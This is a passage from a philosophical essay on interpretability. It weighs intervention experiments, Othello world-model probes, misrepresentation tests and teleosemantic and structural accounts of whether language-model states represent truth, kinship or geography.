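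Evidence of coherence and evidence of use are more convincing together than separately. A probe can find a coherent pattern that the model doesn't use, and changing a state can alter one answer without altering the others that should change with it. An experiment that changes the state and then checks whether the new answers are coherent with each other tests both.

### Should behaviour come first?

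*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal methods are too fragile to settle what a model believes. Its main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for a trial without believing it. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent, so a state could meet most tests for belief and still be only acceptance. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by changing the context. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when the practical stakes change, while acceptance may not.

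Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with behaviour in many different conversations, with different prompts, tools and histories. They draw on a similar argument by researchers in neuroscience, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They also call for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They don't reject work on internal states, but they think behaviour should guide it and that it can't be the largest part of the answer.

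Slocum and colleagues' results support testing a model through conversation. The ordinary truth probe did not distinguish prompted beliefs from trained ones, but arguing with the model did. In Qin and colleagues' study, however, conversation could not have distinguished tagging from binding, because both produce the same answers to every ordinary story.

I think Friedman and Duede are right to begin with behaviour but underestimate how much internal methods can add. Behavioural tests should establish which inferences a model makes, and in which contexts. Intervening on a particular state can then test whether it is responsible for those inferences.

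### A test for *daughter*

Suppose someone claims that a language model's state for the first relationship in "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol" has the role of *daughter*. The natural test is to replace that state with the corresponding one from "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Both stories also say that everyone is female, that all the relationships are by birth, and that Alice owns a bicycle. Before making the replacement, the experimenter lists what should change and what shouldn't.

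| Question | Before | After | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Beth Alice's daughter? | Yes | No | Finding the state |
| Is Beth Alice's mother? | No | Yes | Finding the state |
| Is Alice Beth's mother? | Yes | No | Should change |
| Is Alice older than Beth? | Yes | No | Should change |
| Is Beth descended from Alice? | Yes | No | Should change |
| Is Carol Alice's granddaughter? | Yes | No | Should change |
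| Is Carol Beth's daughter? | Yes | Yes | Should stay |
| Are Alice and Beth related? | Yes | Yes | Should stay |
| Does Alice own a bicycle? | Yes | Yes | Should stay |

The model has to answer all of these correctly for both versions of the story before anyone intervenes. Otherwise a wrong answer after the swap could just mean the model is bad at the task. It should also answer them correctly in several contexts, such as a casual chat and a dispute over a will, to address Friedman and Duede's worry about acceptance.

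The experimenter then uses a method such as DAS to look for a small part of the activation that controls the first two answers. The search should cover only the first sentence, from "has" to "Beth". Copying every state from the other story would amount to giving the model that story, so all the answers would change whatever any one state meant. Once the search has found a layer and a subspace, the experimenter doesn't adjust them to improve the remaining answers.

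The real test uses new names and the questions that played no part in the search. For each question that should change, let m be the log probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. Then

transfer = (m after the swap − m for the original story) / (m for the other story − m for the original story)

A transfer of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as rewriting the story. If m is −4 for the original story, 4 for the other story and 2 after the swap, transfer is 6/8, or 0.75. For questions whose answers should stay the same, the score is the proportion of answers that do. The false memories described by Qin and colleagues are a good reason to ask about each relationship in both directions, and to include "who" questions as well as yes-or-no ones.

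The scores need to be compared with several baselines. Swapping random directions, with changes of the same size, shows how easily any disturbance alters the answers. Another baseline comes from running the search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search produces the first two answers there too, success on the other questions counts as evidence only if it exceeds the untrained copy's. The experimenter should also make the usual checks for spurious success, including swaps between stories with the same relationship.

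The hardest comparisons use related concepts. If the source story says "Alice has niece Beth", Beth should stop being Alice's descendant but remain her relative, and Carol should no longer be Alice's granddaughter. If this swap instead gives the same answers as the one with "mother", the state may record only that Beth isn't Alice's daughter. If copying the state from a source that says "Alice is younger than Beth", without mentioning family, made Beth Alice's mother as effectively as the original swap did, the state would represent something like seniority, which also applies to bosses and employees.

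The claim would be false if the swap reliably changed whether the model called Beth a daughter or a mother, but changed its conclusions about age, descent and grandchildren no more than random directions did, because the state would then control the words without supporting the inferences. For a fair test, the experimenter should set thresholds in advance, such as an average transfer of at least 0.8 on the first two questions and less than 0.2 on the others. These numbers are arbitrary, and a result in between would suggest that the state has part of the role. Even a clear failure would refute only the claim about this state. Later tokens may hold copies of the relationship, as they seemed to in some of Qin and colleagues' experiments, so the model could still have the concept *daughter* in a form that this swap didn't change.

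## Which content a state has, and when it is wrong

A state could pass every test for the role of *daughter* and still represent something slightly different, such as "person the story calls a daughter". Evidence about information, use and inference narrows down a state's content but often leaves several descriptions that fit. This happens with networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks are also useful for studying mistakes, because a short program can compute the correct board after every move without using the network's output.

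### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and only 0.01% after. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened on C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

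Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong. This is only slightly better than recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of the rest, which would get about 24% wrong because about 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the familiar worry that such a probe might have computed the board itself. Li and colleagues' control largely answers this worry, since the same kind of probe got at least 25.4% wrong on an untrained copy of the network.

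To test whether the network uses this board information, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the legal moves it left out and the illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

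### Black or mine?

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network uses a linear code for whether a disc belongs to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). The linear probes they trained to read this distinction were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for linear probes for black and white. The results above had seemed to show that the network represents black and white discs in a non-linear code.

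The two results fit together because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and the turn. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 is black and −1 is white.

| Turn | Owner | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black's | Yours | −1 | +1 | White |
| White's | Mine | +1 | −1 | White |
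| White's | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

If we plot m against t, the two black cases are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. The network doesn't need to, because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out.

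Nanda and colleagues edited the board by adding a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. *MetaOthello* (2026) applied the same kind of edit to networks trained on several versions of the game. Directions from the standard game could be used to edit boards in a variant, even when the probes for the two games were only moderately similar.

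A single edit isn't enough to tell whether a direction represents "mine" or "black", because on black's turn, changing "mine" to "yours" is the same as turning a black disc white. Adding the same vector on both players' turns separates the two readings, since a direction for "black" would have the wrong effect on half of those turns. Nanda and colleagues found a low error rate over 1,000 partial games, which presumably included both players' turns, so their result favours "mine".

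That is good evidence about the code the later layers use, but it fits more than one description of the content. Black always moves first, so "black" and "the first player's colour" pick out the same discs in every game, and no experiment on this network could show which of the two the states represent. A program generated the games, so there were no physical discs for the states to represent. One could say that the states represent a position in the game, or only a variable that determines which moves the program might produce next.

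The network also encodes whether the latest move flipped each disc. Subtracting the direction for "flipped" reduced errors from 1.686 to 0.486. Undoing a flip and changing a disc's owner lead to the same board, so this result doesn't show which of the two changes the later layers respond to.

Nanda and colleagues warn about researchers "projecting our preconceptions" onto networks. They imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description might be more natural for a network that calculates gravity, because Newton's law uses squared distance.

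### Correcting a wrong state

All these edits replace a correct board with a false one. A test of misrepresentation has to start with a state that is already wrong and correct it. Harding defines two interventions for this.

A *modify* intervention moves the state towards a chosen label. As in Harding's test of use, the edit has to work for every plausible probe and leave other properties roughly unchanged. She measures the gap between a probe's prediction and the label with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the chosen label is certain, this is simply

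gap = −log p(chosen label)

where p is the probability the probe gives that label. In her example of a model that treats "waltzes" as a verb, suppose a probe gives "noun" a probability of 10%. An edit that raises this to 80% reduces the gap from 2.30 to 0.22.

A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention in which the chosen label is the true one. If it improves the output as expected, the original state misrepresented the input. We must establish the true label without using the model's answer. If we called a state wrong whenever the answer was wrong, any edit that improved the answer would count as a correction, including one that compensated for a fault elsewhere.

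Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment that comes close to this test. In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models. They then pushed each activation towards or away from the value that matched the city's true coordinates, and asked the model which country the city was in. The answers got much worse when they pushed away from that value and slightly but significantly better when they pushed towards it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

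The true coordinates come from a map, so the standard is independent of the models' answers. But an overall gain in accuracy doesn't show that the models had represented any particular city in the wrong place, because strengthening all the location information might also raise accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if the gains came from cities the probes had placed wrongly and the edits didn't change how the models represented the cities' other properties.

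Othello would allow a cleaner test. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal, which leaves many mistakes to study. An experimenter could replay each game in an ordinary program to get the true board, then compare it with the board that several probes read from the network. If the probes agree on "mine" for a square that is really "yours", and the network's illegal move would be legal on the board they read, that would suggest the network acted on a false board. Correcting that square in the network's internal state should then make the illegal move much less likely.

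| Board read by the probes | Top move | Likely explanation | Expected effect of correcting the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the move would be legal on it | Illegal | Misrepresentation | The move changes |
| Right | Illegal | Later layers misuse a correct board | There is nothing to correct |
| Wrong | Legal | The square doesn't matter, or another mechanism chose the move | Little or no change |

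Random edits of the same size should remove fewer of the illegal moves. The case in the second row is like Yetman's example of a driver who gets lost by holding an accurate map upside down.

The third row is probably common late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, and their probes became less accurate. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough to find a legal move, so the network may not need to represent every square correctly. It still uses its board representation to some extent, since editing that representation in late positions reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112. But if correcting a particular square makes no difference to the output, Harding's test gives no reason to call the error there a misrepresentation.

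Even after a successful correction, someone could still describe the state as always right. If the network mistook ownership only after long sequences of flips, they could say the state means "mine, or yours after a long sequence of flips". *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the problem of the frog that snaps at a bee to interpretability, using the example of a state that responds to horses and also to a cow at night. The state may represent only horses and be wrong about the cow, even though it seems to have two meanings.

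One reader of that essay suggested looking at the predictions the state leads to. An observer who confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse has made a mistake. If the observer thinks that brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, "horse, or cow at night" is a fair description of the state. This is close to conceptual-role theory, because the content depends on what follows from the state. The approach works well when we already know what the predictions are about. For a language model, though, the predictions are probabilities for the next token, and we are still trying to find out whether anything inside the model is about horses.

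### What training selected for

The essay's own answer comes from teleosemantics. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so only the pumping is their function. A heart keeps that function even when it fails to pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of representing horses and sometimes fail at it.

In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau applies this to monkeys' alarm calls. The leopard call makes monkeys run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Each call is true in the situation where the response helps the monkeys survive. In a network, the later layers correspond to the monkeys that hear the call.

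Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use this approach to explain how a language model's states could refer to anything. They start from Stevan Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every symbol is defined by more symbols. A model trained on text seems to have the same problem with vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside a state's links to other words, sensory states, shared usage or a body of knowledge, because none of these alone explains how the state connects to what it represents.

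In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière restate their two requirements. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have kept it because it carried that information. They say a language model can meet the first requirement indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote its training text, much as we can learn about quarks from books. For the second, they point to fine-tuning, in which raters reward accurate answers. They think predicting text may also be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

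On this account, adding a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding a model's states. A model that takes in pictures might represent only patterns of pixels if its training rewarded nothing more. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with grounded states understands language or has a mind. They also allow that the contents of those states may be partly "alien" and fail to match any human concept.

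The most direct challenge is *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026). It accepts the teleosemantic standard but concludes that pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects their states towards human beliefs. If a text wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, pre-training rewards the model for predicting "Sydney", and fine-tuning also rewards that answer if the rater believes it. Arai and Tsugawa similarly argue that models have access to the truth only through people, who can distort it.

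A comparison with frogs strengthens the challenge. Frogs snap at small black things in the air, but a frog that swallows a pellet gets no food, so evolution favoured catching flies over catching whatever looks like a fly. A language model, by contrast, gets the full reward for a false answer if its rater believes it. When the true answer differs from the one the rater would believe, this kind of training favours the latter.

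Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' beliefs are usually true, and that the facts explain why raters hold them. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also observes that people often have only indirect links to the things they talk about. The reply is more convincing when raters check answers against evidence, and stronger still when training doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the results, for example when it involves running a program the model has written. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models whose training links what they perceive to whether their actions succeed. But these replies apply to particular kinds of training, so we can't assume that they hold for every state in every language model.

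In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) rejects the comparison with animals altogether. A child can recognise and follow cats before learning the word "cat", and then attach the word to that experience. A language model's connection to cats comes entirely from the people who wrote and rated its text. Teleosemanticists can answer that their theory requires the right kind of selection, not experience. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training meets that requirement. The disagreement is about what reference is, so better evidence about training wouldn't resolve it.

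Even researchers who accept the theory may find it hard to apply. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) ask both whether a mechanism helps a system succeed now and whether training kept it for that reason. They found evidence of present usefulness in a simple simulated agent and in a set of word vectors, but couldn't certify the claim about training for either. Switching a mechanism off tests only whether it is useful now. To test why training kept it, one might retrain copies of the network under conditions where the mechanism gives no advantage and see whether it still develops.

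### Structures that the system exploits

Williams starts from maps instead of signals. On this account, a system exploits a structural match only if its processing is sensitive to the map's internal relations and its success depends on how well those relations match those of the thing represented.

The first requirement rules out a match between things in the world and slight differences in the colour of brain cells, because nothing in the brain responds to those differences. The second rules out a match between a frog's brain activity and distant asteroids, because the asteroids have nothing to do with the frog's success.

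Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who extracted the vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to the state for another country. This moved the model towards "Beijing" for "China" and towards "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

The results don't show whether the states match the facts about capitals or the statistics of which words appear together. Warsaw is Poland's capital, but the word "Warsaw" also often appears near "Poland". Williams suggests adjusting the geometry of the states in two ways, one that improves the match with real capitals and one that improves the match with word statistics. If one adjustment improves the model's performance more than the other, that is evidence that the model uses the corresponding structure. Countries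 such as Australia and Nigeria are useful test cases, because "Sydney" and "Lagos" may appear with them more often than their capitals do.

But we first have to decide what counts as good performance. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. A model that has only learned to predict text succeeds when its predictions are probable, while one that raters have rewarded for accuracy succeeds when its answers are true. Williams therefore objects that Chen and colleagues should have scored their pre-trained models by the probability of their answers.

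This makes the account depend on selection history, so the 2026 challenge also applies to it. If fine-tuning rewards agreement with raters, the relevant structure may be that of the raters' beliefs. Harding avoids the problem by choosing the task herself, but the content is then relative to her choice.

Williams's account still has an advantage when a model has only learned to predict text. Such a model might use real geography as a step towards predicting words. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capitals and then add mistakes. The Othello network seems to do something similar when it uses a board to predict a list of moves. The aim of training therefore doesn't determine what the intermediate states represent.

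### True, or accepted as true?

A state in a language model that separates true statements from false ones might track which statements people accept rather than which are true, since on most datasets these are the same statements. Herrmann and Levinstein think models may well track truth, because doing so is useful for many tasks.

A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer can help show whether a state represents what is true or what people accept. In one such puzzle, a lamp and a bulb cost $2.40 together, and the lamp costs $2 more than the bulb. The bulb costs 20 cents, but many people would say 40. The experimenter writes many new puzzles of this kind, checks that the model can solve them, and surveys people to find out which answers they accept. The last column gives invented readings of the state, from 0 for "false" to 1 for "true".

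| Statement | True | Accepted in the survey | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp costs more than the bulb | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| The bulb costs 20 cents | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| The bulb costs 40 cents | No | Yes | 0.3 |
| The bulb costs $3 | No | No | 0.1 |

The effect of truth is the average reading for true statements minus the average for false ones:

(0.9 + 0.8)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.65

The effect of acceptance is the same calculation for accepted and rejected statements:

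(0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15

These readings would favour truth, although "what careful people would accept" would fit them too.

The experimenter should then change the state and ask the model for the price of three bulbs and for its forecast of the most popular answer in the survey. If the state marks what the model takes to be true, raising the reading for "the bulb costs 40 cents" should move the price from 60 cents towards $1.20 and leave the forecast at 40 cents. If the state marks acceptance, lowering that reading should change the forecast and leave the price unchanged.

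Suppose every test result suggests that the state represents truth, but records show that raters rewarded whatever they believed, including wrong answers to similar puzzles. A conceptual-role theorist like Block could say that the state marks what the model takes to be true, because the model uses it that way in reasoning. On the view in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the state's function would be to track what people believe. Its high reading for "the bulb costs 20 cents" would then be a mistake because people don't believe that statement, even though it is true.

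Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that training kept the state because raters were usually right, so information about the facts was useful. For Williams, it would matter whether matching the facts or matching people's opinions contributed more to the model's success, and what its training counted as success. Cojocariu would deny that the state refers to lamps or bulbs at all.

These theorists could accept every measurement of the network and still disagree. Some of the disagreement would disappear if, during training, a program had checked every answer by doing the arithmetic, because there would then be no reason to say that the state's function was to track the raters' mistakes. Cojocariu's objection would remain, because the program has never encountered a lamp either.
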